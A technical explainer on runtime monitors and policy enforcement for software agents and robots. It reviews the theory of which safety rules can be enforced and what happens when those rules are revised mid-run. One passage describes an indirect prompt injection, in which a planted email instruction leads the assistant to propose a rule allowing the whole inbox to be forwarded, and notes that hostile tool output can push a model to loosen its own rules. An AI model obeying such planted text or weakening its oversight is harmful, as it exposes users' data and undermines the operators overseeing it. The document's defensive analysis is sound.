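# Runtime enforcement of safety policies that are revised from an agent's action history

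## What a runtime monitor does, and what it means to revise its policy

A runtime monitor observes a computer system while it runs and can intervene in what the system does. The system may be an ordinary program, a software agent that runs on a language model, or a robot. The monitor usually checks each action against a set of rules just before the action takes effect, then allows, blocks or changes it. Operating systems have worked this way for decades. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system first checks whether the program's user has the right to read it. Firewalls check network traffic in much the same way.

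The rules may also change while the system is running. An operator who finds something alarming in an agent's log will want to tighten the rules at once without shutting the agent down, and some agent systems have a language model propose new rules after each step. Changing the rules during a run can cause problems that fixed rules don't. The monitor may have thrown away information that the new rules require, or the system may be halfway through something they forbid.

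### Events, traces and policies

The first example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for its user. It comes from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of monitors for agents that call software tools. The assistant has three rules. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a fixed daily cap (say 500 euros). After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing. The second example is a robot that delivers parcels in a building where people walk. Suppose it may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second in an empty corridor, must keep below 0.5 metres per second whenever a person is within two metres, and must stay out of areas that the staff have closed.

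An event is one observable step of such a system, such as a tool call with its arguments, a motor command or a sensor reading. The trace is the sequence of events in one run, and the history is the part of the trace that has happened so far. A short trace of the assistant might be an inbox search, a transfer of 200 euros to a supplier and an email with the receipt. The robot's trace mixes motor commands with distance readings and clock ticks. A motor command is a controllable event because the monitor can prevent it, while a person stepping out of a doorway is an observable-only event because the monitor can only register it.

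A policy is a set of permitted traces, and a run complies when its trace belongs to the set. This definition excludes some requirements that security engineers also call policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) mentions a requirement that the cryptographic keys from all runs, taken together, be uniformly distributed. A monitor cannot check this requirement because it observes one run at a time, and no single run can meet or break it.

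Some violations happen at a definite point and can't be undone by later actions. If the assistant transfers 300 euros to a recipient in the morning and 250 to the same recipient in the afternoon, it has broken the cap, and nothing it does afterward can make that day's trace compliant. A finite history that no continuation can make compliant is called a bad prefix. A policy is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) illustrates this with a policy that permits only two infinite strings, all zeros and all ones. Any other string contains 01 or 10, and the prefix ending there is bad.

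Other requirements demand that something good eventually happens. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. An assistant that has paid but not sent a confirmation has not yet complied, but it still can at any later time. A liveness property is a policy under which every finite history has at least one compliant continuation, so no finite history can establish a violation. Ligatti and colleagues note that a policy that is neither a safety property nor a liveness property combines one of each. "Stay under the cap and confirm every payment" is an example.

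Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. Schneider shows this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) with access to a shared resource. "Nobody waits forever" has no bad prefixes, but "nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds" does, because a long enough wait is itself a violation. This matters in practice because Schneider proved in the same paper that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties.

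All of this assumes that the events are labeled correctly. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending that its author has found and listed, and that some may be deep inside the system. For example, the assistant could leak a bank statement through the description field of a calendar invitation, which no rule about email would catch. Ray adds that some labels depend on meaning, which was rarely a problem with older programs. A few lines of code can check the payment cap and the revocation exactly, but a classifier has to judge whether an email contains personal data, and it will sometimes be wrong. A proof about the monitor then holds only if the classifier's answers are correct.

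### Soundness and transparency

A passive monitor only observes and reports. A gate decides before each action and can only allow or block it. For monitors that intervene, Ligatti and colleagues compare the sequence of actions the system attempts with the sequence observed outside it after the monitor intervenes. The monitor is sound if the observed sequence always satisfies the policy, and transparent if it leaves compliant runs unchanged. Their more general definition of transparency also accepts a different sequence with the same meaning. Ray's definition for gates is stricter about timing. It requires the two sequences to match at every step of a compliant run, so the gate never delays a legitimate payment to see what follows.

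Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. A gate that blocks every tool call is useless, but it is sound for all three of the assistant's rules, because the assistant cannot leak anything without sending it. Schneider's theory has the same limiting case. A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any looser safety property, and the strictest policy permits no traces at all. A gate that allows every call is perfectly transparent but provides no protection.

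Together, the requirements mean that a gate must block any action that would complete a bad prefix and must allow every other action, because the run could still be compliant. Once a recipient has received 300 euros under the 500-euro cap, the gate must allow a transfer of 200 euros and block one of 201.

Blocking everything is not always sound, either. If the robot must move out of a fire doorway within ten seconds, a gate that refuses all motor commands while it stands there causes the violation.

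Revising a policy makes it ambiguous what it means for the monitor to be sound. Suppose the user lowers the cap from 500 to 300 euros at noon, and one recipient received 400 in the morning. Every transfer complied with the rule in force when the assistant made it. But if the new cap applies to the whole day, the history is already a bad prefix, and no gate can reverse the transfers. Whoever revises the rule must decide whether it covers earlier actions before anyone can prove, or even test, that the monitor is sound.

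### From the reference monitor to tool calls

The idea of a single checkpoint for every access goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run his own programs. Keeping outsiders off the machine would not stop such a user. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a matrix, with users and programs as rows, the things they might use as columns, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells.

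Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The report found that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, did not meet these requirements. GCOS III suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program did work on a user's behalf, and the supervisor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

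Schneider's 2000 paper formalized this engineering idea as a mathematical class that includes reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protection. It also describes prototypes that merge the monitor into the machine code of the program it controls. Ligatti and colleagues then studied more powerful monitors, which can suppress an action or insert one of their own.

Monitors for software agents apply the same scheme in a new place. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts its monitor between the agent and its tools, because every external effect passes through a tool call and because a program can check a call's name and typed arguments, whereas the agent's reasoning is free text. The monitor compares each call with a list of rules that allow or forbid it, and blocks any call that matches no rule. The threat closely resembles Anderson's. The agent holds valid credentials,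 but an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection.

Anderson's requirements apply here with little change. No tool may bypass the check, and the agent must not be able to write to the rules or the monitor's memory. If the rules can be revised during a run, the requirements also cover whatever produces the revisions, because it is part of the security mechanism. A language model in that role is far too large to meet the requirement that the mechanism be small enough for complete analysis.

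### Three ways in which rules can depend on the past

"A monitor that takes the agent's past into account" may refer to any of three arrangements, and results for one do not automatically hold for another.

The simplest case is a fixed rule about history, such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file". Schneider gives almost exactly this rule and enforces it with a two-state machine. The first state allows sending. The first file read moves the machine to the second state, which has no transition for a send, so an attempt to send stops the program. The policy is the same set of traces throughout, although the program's rights may appear to shrink. Basin and colleagues (2012) accordingly count history-based access control among the safety properties.

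The questions about a fixed rule are whether a monitor can enforce it and how much of the past the monitor must store. The file rule needs one bit. The payment cap needs a running total for each recipient and day. Schneider also mentions a rule that at each step some value must equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires storing a number that can grow without limit. Since a fixed rule never changes, there is no need to ask when a change takes effect.

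In the next arrangement the rules do change, and a known function determines how. A revision is a change to the policy while the system runs, and a revision rule is a function that takes the history and returns the policy now in force. "After a near miss in a corridor, halve the speed limit there until midnight" is a revision rule for the robot. Schneider's access-control example is similar. Its state holds the current set of rights. One event adds a right and another removes one, provided that whoever makes the change controls the object, and the updated set must permit every later operation.

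Schneider saw no value in forcing a separation between events that change rights and events that only use them, though he acknowledged that others disagreed. On his view, a starting policy and its revision rule form one larger fixed policy, and whether it can be enforced depends on whether it is a safety property. A monitor may have to remember more when its policy can be revised, however. Enforcing the speed limit requires only the robot's current speed and position, but revising it also requires a record of near misses. Revision also makes timing matter, because a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second when its limit drops to 0.75 cannot comply until it has braked.

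The last arrangement is revision from outside, in which a person or a language model reads the log and writes new rules. Two operators may draw different conclusions from the same log, so the history no longer determines the policy. A language model with fixed settings may also compute a function of the log, but nobody can state that function in advance or prove anything useful about the policies it will return. In Ray's revocation rule, the user who revokes access acts from outside, but the policy already provides for that event, so it remains a fixed rule. If the user instead wrote a restriction that nobody had foreseen, that would be revision from outside.

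Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, revises an agent's rules as the agent works. In their example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice, and the initial rules permit only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. A language model therefore proposes rules that also allow the assistant to read mail and post to Slack, and once the account name is known, it proposes restricting posts to that account. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model may follow it and propose a rule that allows the forwarding. Before any proposal takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) determines whether the new rules permit anything the old ones did not. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the permissions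 and holds changes that expand them until someone approves.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises a Progent update step that uses one prompt to decide whether an update is due and another to write it. The paper objects that hostile text in a tool's output may persuade the model to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this only as far as the approver is reliable, and Progent has a setting that approves every expansion automatically.

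Memory is a harder problem when the policy is revised, because nobody knew in advance which past events the new rules would depend on. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026; Joshua Schneider, not the Fred Schneider of the 2000 paper) study this problem in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*. They examine when a monitor can switch to a new policy using only what it has already stored, and then give the same verdicts as if it had checked the new policy from the beginning. Their example is a public registry that must notify people of certain administrative actions within 30 days. If the law shortens the period to 15 days, the switch is always possible, because the monitor has already been counting the days. If the old policy permitted everything, the monitor did not need to store anything, so it cannot switch to any policy that depends on the past.

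A correct verdict may still come too late. If the registry is on day 20 without a notice when the period shrinks to 15 days, the monitor has enough information to detect the violation, but nobody can now prevent it. The timing of a revision therefore needs a separate decision. Shi and colleagues treat narrowing as safe because it only removes permissions, which is reasonable as long as the agent has no outstanding obligations, meaning duties that past events created under the old policy and that it has not yet met. An assistant that has made a payment but not yet confirmed it has such an obligation, and it can no longer meet it if it loses permission to send email at that moment. Similarly, if staff close a corridor while the robot is inside, a ban on driving there also stops it from leaving. Hublet and colleagues point to research on generating control software in which the main problem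 is to delay a change until the system can make it safely. By contrast, they expect a monitor to respond to whatever changes occur around it.

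## Proofs about monitors that can only stop or block actions

The weakest monitor that can intervene can respond to a coming violation only by ending the run. Schneider proved that such a monitor cannot enforce a large class of policies, and later researchers tightened his result by dropping assumptions that real monitors don't meet. The limits also apply to revised policies. For example, this monitor cannot enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed", whether the rule was in the original policy or was added by a revision.

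### What the monitor sees and what it can do

Schneider's monitor runs alongside one program, the target, and observes each step just before the target takes it. The monitor uses only the history and the next step, and cannot predict later steps or determine what the target would have done with different input. Schneider therefore leaves out compilers and theorem provers, which read a program's text before it runs and draw conclusions about all its possible runs. He also leaves out tools that rewrite a program before it starts.

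A gate on an agent's tool calls is more lenient than Schneider's monitor, because it usually refuses one call and lets the agent try another. Schneider also considered monitors that can refuse a step without ending the run. Such a monitor can enforce the same policies as the original if it may also end the run, but fewer if it must always let the target continue. For example, a rule might limit the number of steps that a user may wait for a printer. When the limit has run out and the target still cannot supply the printer, any further step is a violation, so the monitor has to end the run.

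### The three conditions

Schneider defines a security policy very broadly, as any test on the set of all runs that a program can produce. He then derives three conditions that the test must meet for a monitor of this kind to enforce it. Here ok(σ) denotes a test on a single run σ.

1. The policy judges each run alone. A program complies exactly when ok(σ) holds for every run σ that it can produce.
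2. Violations persist. If ok(τ) fails for a finite history τ, it also fails for every continuation of τ.
3. Violations appear in finite time. If ok(σ) fails, it already fails for some finite prefix of σ.

The policy has to judge each run separately because the monitor observes only one run. Violations have to appear in finite time because a monitor that rejects a run must do so at a particular step.

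Persistence follows from the fact that a program may halt at any moment. Suppose a payment violates the policy until it is confirmed. If the monitor lets the payment through and the assistant crashes before confirming it, the monitor has allowed a run that violates the policy. A sound monitor must therefore stop the run before the payment, which also rules out every continuation in which the confirmation would have arrived.

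If a run violates the policy, some finite prefix of the run already violates it, because violations appear in finite time. No continuation of that prefix complies, because violations persist, making it a bad prefix. Every violating run therefore has a bad prefix, which means the policy is a safety property.

The converse also holds. If a policy is a safety property, every violating run has a bad prefix that is itself a violation, so violations appear in finite time. A finite history that violates the policy contains a bad prefix, and so do all its continuations, so violations persist. For policies that judge runs one at a time, persistence and finite detection together are therefore equivalent to being a safety property.

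Schneider's theorem shows that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, not that they can enforce all of them. Schneider himself gave an example of a safety property that they cannot enforce.

If several monitors watch the same target and any of them can stop it, together they enforce all of their policies. The email assistant could have one monitor for personal data, another for the payment cap and another for revocation. An operator could add one more at noon without changing the others, although the new monitor would start with no record of the assistant's actions that morning.

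### Why information-flow policies are out of reach

An information-flow policy limits what an outsider can infer from a system's behaviour. Suppose a colleague asks the email assistant whether its user is free on Tuesday, and the user's private calendar may contain a hospital appointment that day. An assistant that answers "yes" or "no" at random can produce four runs, because it can give either answer whether or not the appointment is there, so the colleague learns nothing from the answer. A truthful assistant answers "no" if there is an appointment and "yes" if there isn't, so it can produce only two runs, and the colleague can tell from the answer whether the appointment is there.

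Both runs of the truthful assistant are also possible runs of the random one, so a test that judges each run alone must accept the truthful assistant if it accepts the random one. Schneider's argument has the same form. The set of all conceivable runs satisfies an information-flow policy because nothing in it is correlated with anything else, but a subset in which one variable always matches another can violate the policy. If a policy judges each run alone, removing runs can never cause a violation.

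Blocking makes this worse because a gate removes runs. If a gate on the random assistant blocked "yes" whenever there was an appointment and "no" whenever there wasn't, only the runs of the truthful assistant would remain, and the gate would have created the leak.

Monitors that are said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that rules out leaks. For example, the policy "send nothing after reading a private file" stops the assistant from sending the file's contents in a message, but it also blocks every harmless message the assistant might have sent after reading the file.

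### The security automaton, step by step

Schneider described these policies with a machine he called a security automaton. It has a set of states, one or more of which are initial, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and event. The monitor keeps track of all the states the automaton could be in. When an event arrives, the monitor works out which states can follow. If there are none, it terminates the target before the event takes effect. The automaton has no final states, so it can accept a run that never ends.

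The automaton for "no send after reading a file" has two states, "no file read" and "file read". This is how it processes a run in which the assistant tries to send two emails.

| Next event | State before | Transition | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search inbox | No file read | Permitted | No file read |
| Send email | No file read | Permitted | No file read |
| Read file | No file read | Permitted | File read |
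| Search inbox | File read | Permitted | File read |
| Send email | File read | None | The monitor ends the run |

The two attempts to send may be identical, including the recipient and text. The monitor treats them differently only because of the state, which summarises everything in the history that this policy depends on.

Another of Schneider's automata covers a simple sale. Once a customer has paid, the only operation the automaton permits the seller is serving that customer. The monitor still cannot make the seller serve the customer, because the seller can do nothing at all, and no history in which it does nothing is a bad prefix.

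Running an automaton beside a real program can be slow if the monitor has to examine every machine instruction. Schneider's solution is to forward an event to the monitor only when it could change the automaton's state or end the run. For instance, the monitor doesn't need to check emails before the first file read. This requires a filter that chooses which events reach the monitor, so a target that can tamper with the filter can defeat the monitor without altering the monitor itself.

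### Safety properties that no monitor can compute

Schneider's three conditions assume the monitor can tell whether the next step is a violation. Suppose a rule forbids the assistant to start any script that would run forever. This is a safety property, because the violation happens when the assistant starts the script and nothing later can undo it. To enforce the rule without blocking scripts that would finish, the monitor would have to determine whether any given script finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every script.

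Viswanathan added a computability requirement to Schneider's account in 2000. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) then modeled the target in more detail, as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with three tapes. One tape carries input that arrives during the run, another is private working space that the monitor cannot read, and the third records the events that the monitor can observe. The model separates two reasons why enforcement may fail. The relevant events may never appear on the third tape, in which case no monitor can enforce the policy. Or they may appear there, but the monitor lacks the computing power to act on them, in which case a more powerful one might succeed.

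The model also helps explain why checking a program while it runs can be easier than checking it beforehand. One of the paper's policies forbids programs from writing to the first 512 cells of their storage, which stand for the boot sector of a hard disk. A monitor can enforce this by comparing the address of each write with a list. An analysis that approves or rejects programs in advance has to determine whether a program will ever make such a write, and no algorithm can do that for every program. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it only checks the next step of the current run.

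Hamlen and colleagues also found an error in the earlier work. The class of policies that Schneider and Viswanathan had described, which seemed to match what monitors can enforce, is only an upper bound. It contains some policies that nobody could enforce even by rewriting the program before it runs. Monitors cannot enforce those policies either, because engineers can build a monitor into the program it controls, which makes monitoring a special case of rewriting. Monitors can enforce exactly those policies in the class that program rewriting can also enforce.

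### Monitors with little memory

A security automaton may have infinitely many states, which no real computer can store. Schneider did not expect this to matter much, because the security policies then in use needed only modest storage and he saw no reason why more specialised ones would need more.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked what a monitor can still enforce when it keeps less of the execution history. His monitor records the set of events that have happened, but not their order or how often each occurred. This is enough to enforce "no send after reading a file", since the monitor only has to check whether the set contains a file read.

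Recording only the set of past actions isn't enough to enforce the payment cap. Suppose the cap is 500 euros and the assistant makes transfers of 200 euros to the same supplier. The set contains "transfer 200 to supplier" after the first transfer and doesn't change after the second, so the monitor cannot allow the second transfer and block the third. The set also doesn't record order. Under the rule "send nothing while a confidential file is open", a monitor that records only that the assistant has opened and closed the file cannot determine whether the assistant has since reopened it.

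Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi (2008) studied the more general case of monitors whose record of the history has a fixed maximum size. This limit also restricts which later policy revisions a monitor can enforce. For example, a monitor that stores only the set of past events can enforce a new rule against sending after a different kind of read, but not a new cap on how many times an action may occur.

### Events that the monitor cannot prevent

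Stopping the target program prevents a violation only if the program causes it. Schneider recognized this problem in his own example, a limit in seconds on how long a user may wait for a resource. The limit is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time continues to pass. Khoury and Hallé (2018) point out in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* that the monitor in Schneider's model can otherwise suppress every action.

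Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, replaced this assumption with a division of events into controllable and observable-only ones. When a controllable event would violate the policy, the monitor can end the run. When an observable-only event does so, the monitor detects the violation and can do nothing about it. The paper gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, which Schneider's theorem did not. A monitor can enforce a policy exactly when

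- the empty history complies,
- an algorithm can determine, for any finite history, whether some compliant trace begins with it, and
- every violating trace has a bad prefix that ends in a controllable event.

The need for an algorithm is the same computability requirement as before. Requiring a controllable event strengthens the definition of a safety property. Each violation must still happen at a definite point, but the monitor must also be able to intervene there.

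A rule about undoing work shows that a safety property can be unenforceable when a monitor cannot prevent some events. Suppose an assistant books a train and then a hotel, and some part of the trip fails. After a failure, the rule requires it to cancel the bookings in reverse order before anything else happens. The assistant cancels the hotel, but another failure occurs before it cancels the train. That breaks the rule, and nothing afterward can repair the violation, so the rule is a safety property. A monitor that could prevent failures would end the run just before the second one, but failures are normally observable-only. A transparent monitor must allow everything up to the hotel cancellation, because it all complies with the rule, and it cannot stop the failure that follows, so no monitor can enforce the rule.

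A monitor can enforce a policy that involves observable-only events if every violation still needs a controllable event to complete it. Another policy from the paper forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can block the login that would complete a violation. The assistant's revocation rule is enforceable for the same reason. The gate cannot control when the user revokes access, but only a later email would break the rule, and the gate can block that email.

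The delivery robot's rule about slowing down near people fails the test. If someone steps out of a doorway while the robot is travelling at full speed, a distance reading completes the violation, so no monitor can enforce the rule as written. The building's staff would have to replace it with a stricter rule, such as one that makes the robot slow down before every doorway.

Basin and colleagues also count administrative changes, such as giving a user a new role, among the events that most monitors can observe but not prevent. A revision that arrives from outside is such an event. Suppose again that the user lowers the payment cap from 500 to 300 euros at noon, after one recipient has received 400. If the new cap covers the whole day, the revision itself completes the bad prefix. Under Basin and colleagues' condition, the rule and its possible revisions, taken together as one policy, are therefore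 unenforceable. If the new cap restricts only transfers made after noon, every violation ends in a transfer, which the gate can block.

An algorithm can always determine in advance whether a monitor can enforce a policy written as a finite-state automaton. If the automaton is deterministic, the algorithm only has to check whether the system can reach, while complying, a state from which an observable-only event leads to a violation. In general, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The time needed may grow exponentially.

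If the automaton may also use a stack, no algorithm can decide enforceability for every policy. The undo rule needs a stack because the assistant may make any number of bookings before a failure and must then cancel them in reverse order. People can still settle this rule's enforceability by hand, as above.

A monitor may also fail because it observes too little. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, study an assistant that helps a woman named Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft and records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The old result is still in the assistant's context, but it applies only to the draft before her edit. A guard on the assistant can suppress the assistant's actions but not Oma's edits.

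If the guard receives only the message that the check succeeded, it cannot distinguish the checked draft from an edited one, so to be sound it must refuse to submit either. Alglave and Cousot prove the general result that a sound guard may accept an observation only if every situation that would produce it is acceptable. The guard can accept all the acceptable situations, and no others, exactly when any two situations that produce the same observation call for the same decision. The remedy is to let the guard observe more, such as the time of the last edit. However, choosing a sufficient set of observation services within a size limit is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

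### Gates for agents that use tools

Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, applies the classical results to gates that approve or block an agent's tool calls. Ray credits the underlying theory to earlier authors. In this setting, actions are irreversible. They also carry data such as names and amounts, so there are infinitely many possible events.

Ray's gates are register machines, which have a finite set of control states, a fixed number of registers that can hold data such as a user's name, and counters. A gate can keep a separate counter for each recipient, even though the number of recipients isn't known in advance. It can also use a fixed list of yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an email contains personal data, which the theorem assumes are always correct.

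The theorem applies to policies that permit at least one trace. A gate of this type can enforce such a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and a register machine of the same type can recognise its good prefixes. A good prefix is a finite history that contains no bad prefix.

One half of the proof builds the gate, which runs the recognising machine on the history. When the agent proposes an action, the gate allows it if the extended history is still good. Otherwise, the gate blocks the action and leaves the machine's state unchanged. The gate is sound because the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix. It never interferes with a compliant run, since every prefix of such a run is good.

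The proof of the converse starts by assuming that a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Some endless trace then violates the policy, even though every prefix of it can still be extended to a compliant trace. For example, the policy might be "every payment is eventually confirmed", and a careless assistant might pay once and then search its inbox forever. For any number of searches, a compliant assistant could make the same payment, search that many times and then confirm. The gate must allow everything the compliant assistant does. Since the gate decides only from the history and the proposed action, and both assistants act identically through the last of those searches, it must allow the careless assistant's searches too. This holds for any number of searches, so the gate allows the whole endless trace and the payment is never confirmed. Ray extends the argument to gates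 that decide partly by chance and finds that randomness doesn't help.

The last step of the printed proof has a gap. Ray defines a sound gate as one that never completes a bad prefix, and concludes that the gate in this argument is unsound because the endless trace has a bad prefix. But the trace is constructed to have none. Under Ray's definition, a gate that allows everything would count as enforcing the confirmation rule, and the theorem would be false. The proof works if soundness means that the entire output must satisfy the policy, as it does for Ligatti and colleagues, because letting out the endless trace then contradicts the gate's soundness.

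It remains to show that a register machine can recognise the good prefixes. The gate itself can serve as this machine if it reads a finite sequence of proposed actions and rejects the sequence at the first action it doesn't allow. A good prefix can continue into a compliant run, so a transparent gate allows all of it. If the sequence contains a bad prefix, a sound gate must refuse the action that completes that prefix.

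Ray also considers any gate that a computer could run, not just register machines. Such a gate can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can recognise its good prefixes. This closely matches the condition of Basin and colleagues when every event is controllable. Ray's model in effect assumes full control, because a blocked action has no external effect and so blocking can never cause a violation. The theorem therefore excludes cases such as a robot that must leave a fire doorway. The theorem also does not cover how the agent responds to a block, which Ray studies separately in experiments. The gates are strictly weaker than edit automata, which could hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives.

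### When a monitor can enforce a rule that nobody can analyse

Rule languages for agents can be complicated, and it is easy to write a rule that has no effect. A basic check is whether a set of rules forbids anything, meaning that it has at least one bad prefix. Ray proves that no algorithm can do this check for every policy whose machine has two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero.

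The proof uses two-counter Minsky machines. Their programs have instructions to add one to a counter, to subtract one from a counter or jump elsewhere if it is zero, and to halt. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it halts. Ray turns each program into a policy with two events, called "advance" and "release" here. On "advance", the policy's automaton executes one instruction of the program. On "release", it moves to a state that permits everything from then on. The only violation is reaching the halt instruction. The policy therefore has a bad prefix exactly when the program halts, so a method for detecting empty rules would also solve the halting problem.

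This policy always permits some action, since "release" is available at every point before the program halts. A gate can also enforce it easily by updating two counters at each event and blocking the "advance" that would reach the halt instruction. As with the boot sector, only the analysis beforehand is impossible.

Spending caps avoid the problem of infinitely many possible values because their counters never go down. Suppose the cap is 500 euros and all amounts are whole euros. Once a total passes 500, it stays above the cap, so totals of 501 and 90,000 lead to the same decisions. An analysis can therefore treat every total above 500 as 501, which leaves 502 possible values.

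It is enough to analyse one recipient, however many there are, because each has a separate counter. If a run exceeds the cap for some recipient, it still does after we delete the transfers to everyone else. A daily cap works the same way, with a new counter for each recipient and day, provided that a trusted clock dates each transfer. The revocation rule is simpler and needs only a record of whether the user has revoked access.

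For policies built from such parts, Ray proves that the check for empty rules is in PSPACE. The preprint includes a program that compares the simplified analysis with the full one for caps of up to three and traces of up to five events. Ray describes the program as a regression check, not a mechanised proof.

Small changes can take a rule outside this class. If refunds restore part of the allowance, the counter falls as well as rises. A rule that one supplier may never receive more than another compares two counters, which Ray's class also excludes because two rising counters can simulate one that also falls. One counts the additions and the other the subtractions, and the simulated counter is at zero when they are equal. A single cap with refunds does not make analysis impossible, since the undecidability proof needs two counters that can both rise and fall, but Ray's guarantee no longer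 covers it. A language model that writes new rules during a run could introduce a refund or a comparison at any revision. The gate could still enforce the new rule, but the operator might have no reliable way to tell whether it forbids anything.

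## Proofs about monitors that can hold back, insert or replace actions

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in a series of papers between 2002 and 2009 that some monitors can enforce more than safety properties. After Schneider's proof, many security researchers had come to believe that no monitor could, however it was able to respond to a violation. A monitor that can hold a payment back until it sees the confirmation can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which no gate can do. This works only if the payment can wait and the assistant carries on as if the payment had already happened.

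### Four kinds of monitor

Monitoring tools that ran arbitrary code in response to a violation already existed, but nobody had worked out which policies they could enforce. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, the 2002 paper that began the series, treated the monitor as a machine that transforms a sequence of events. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, distinguished four such machines by what they can do to the sequence:

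- A truncation automaton lets each event through or ends the run. It is close to Schneider's security automaton.
- A suppression automaton can also drop a single event and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can end the run or add events of its own, but it cannot drop an event and continue.
- An edit automaton can end the run, drop events and add events.

Truncation automata are the weakest of the four and edit automata the strongest. Suppression and insertion automata lie between them, and neither can do everything the other can. An edit automaton can also replace an event by dropping the original and adding another. In their 2005 paper, Ligatti and colleagues reduced the edit automaton to two basic moves, dropping the program's next event and emitting an event without dropping any. To allow an event, the automaton emits a copy and then drops the original. To end the run,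 it drops every event from then on.

Whether the extra powers let a monitor enforce more policies depends on which of the 2003 report's three definitions of enforcement is used. Conservative enforcement requires only soundness. Precise enforcement also requires the monitor to release each event of a compliant run before it considers the next one. Effective enforcement requires soundness and transparency but not this timing, so the monitor may release the events of a compliant run late.

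If the program may produce any sequence of events, all four machines can enforce only safety properties under precise enforcement. The monitor has to release a payment before it sees what comes next, so a crash can leave the payment unconfirmed, as with Schneider's monitor. Inserting events doesn't help, because no further event arrives after the crash for the monitor to react to.

Dropping single events is still useful for safety properties, because the program can keep running. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) describe a server that should answer each request before accepting another, but sometimes accepts a second one first. Their monitor hides the extra request, so outsiders see one request followed by one answer. They prove that suppression can enforce every property written in a safety fragment of their logic, and give a procedure for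 turning each such formula into a monitor.

### Infinite renewal properties

The papers of 2002 and 2003 assumed that every program eventually halts. Under that assumption, an edit automaton can enforce almost any policy that applies to each run separately. It holds back and stores each event, then checks whether the whole sequence so far would comply if the run ended there. If so, it releases everything it has stored. This method requires an algorithm for the check and a policy that allows the empty run, since the monitor may release nothing.

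"Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors" (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the theory to runs that never end. The method then works for policies called infinite renewal properties, under which an endless run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply.

The monitor can release the events it is holding whenever the run so far complies with the policy. If infinitely many prefixes of the run comply, the monitor eventually releases every event. If only finitely many comply, it releases the events in the longest compliant prefix and nothing afterward. The output is then a finite run that complies, even though the program's own run did not.

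A prefix complies here only if it would be acceptable for the run to end at that point. This is stricter than a gate's test, which allows a history with an unconfirmed payment.

Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, because all prefixes of a compliant run comply, while a violating run has only finitely many compliant prefixes, all of them before the violation. Some liveness properties also qualify, such as Ligatti and colleagues' example of a rule that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. Under this rule, a nonempty prefix complies exactly when it includes the audit.

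Another of their examples lets a user collect credentials any number of times before each login, but forbids logging in as the system's administrator. This is not a safety property, because a run that stops after collecting credentials is unfinished but a login would complete it. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing can repair a login as administrator. An edit automaton can enforce the whole rule by holding the credential requests until the login and never releasing an administrator login.

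If compliant runs must come out unchanged, edit automata can enforce almost exactly the infinite renewal properties. The exception is when the history leaves only one compliant continuation and the monitor can compute it. The monitor can then output the rest of the run itself, without waiting for the program.

### Holding a payment until its confirmation

Suppose one confirmation email may cover all the payments made before it. A finite run then complies if no payment comes after the last confirmation. The edit automaton processes a run of the assistant as follows.

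| Event the assistant attempts | Events the monitor releases | Events the monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Search inbox | Search inbox | None |
| Pay supplier A | None | Payment to A |
| Search inbox | None | Payment to A, search |
| Pay supplier B | None | Payment to A, search, payment to B |
| Send confirmation | Payment to A, search, payment to B, confirmation | None |
| Pay supplier C | None | Payment to C |

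If the assistant now crashes or searches its inbox forever, the payment to C never takes effect, but the run the monitor has released is still compliant. When the assistant confirms its payments, the monitor releases every event in its original order, so a compliant run comes out unchanged.

The rule is an infinite renewal property because each confirmation makes the whole action sequence up to that point compliant. If the assistant keeps making payments forever and always confirms them, infinitely many prefixes comply. If some payment is never confirmed, no prefix that includes it complies.

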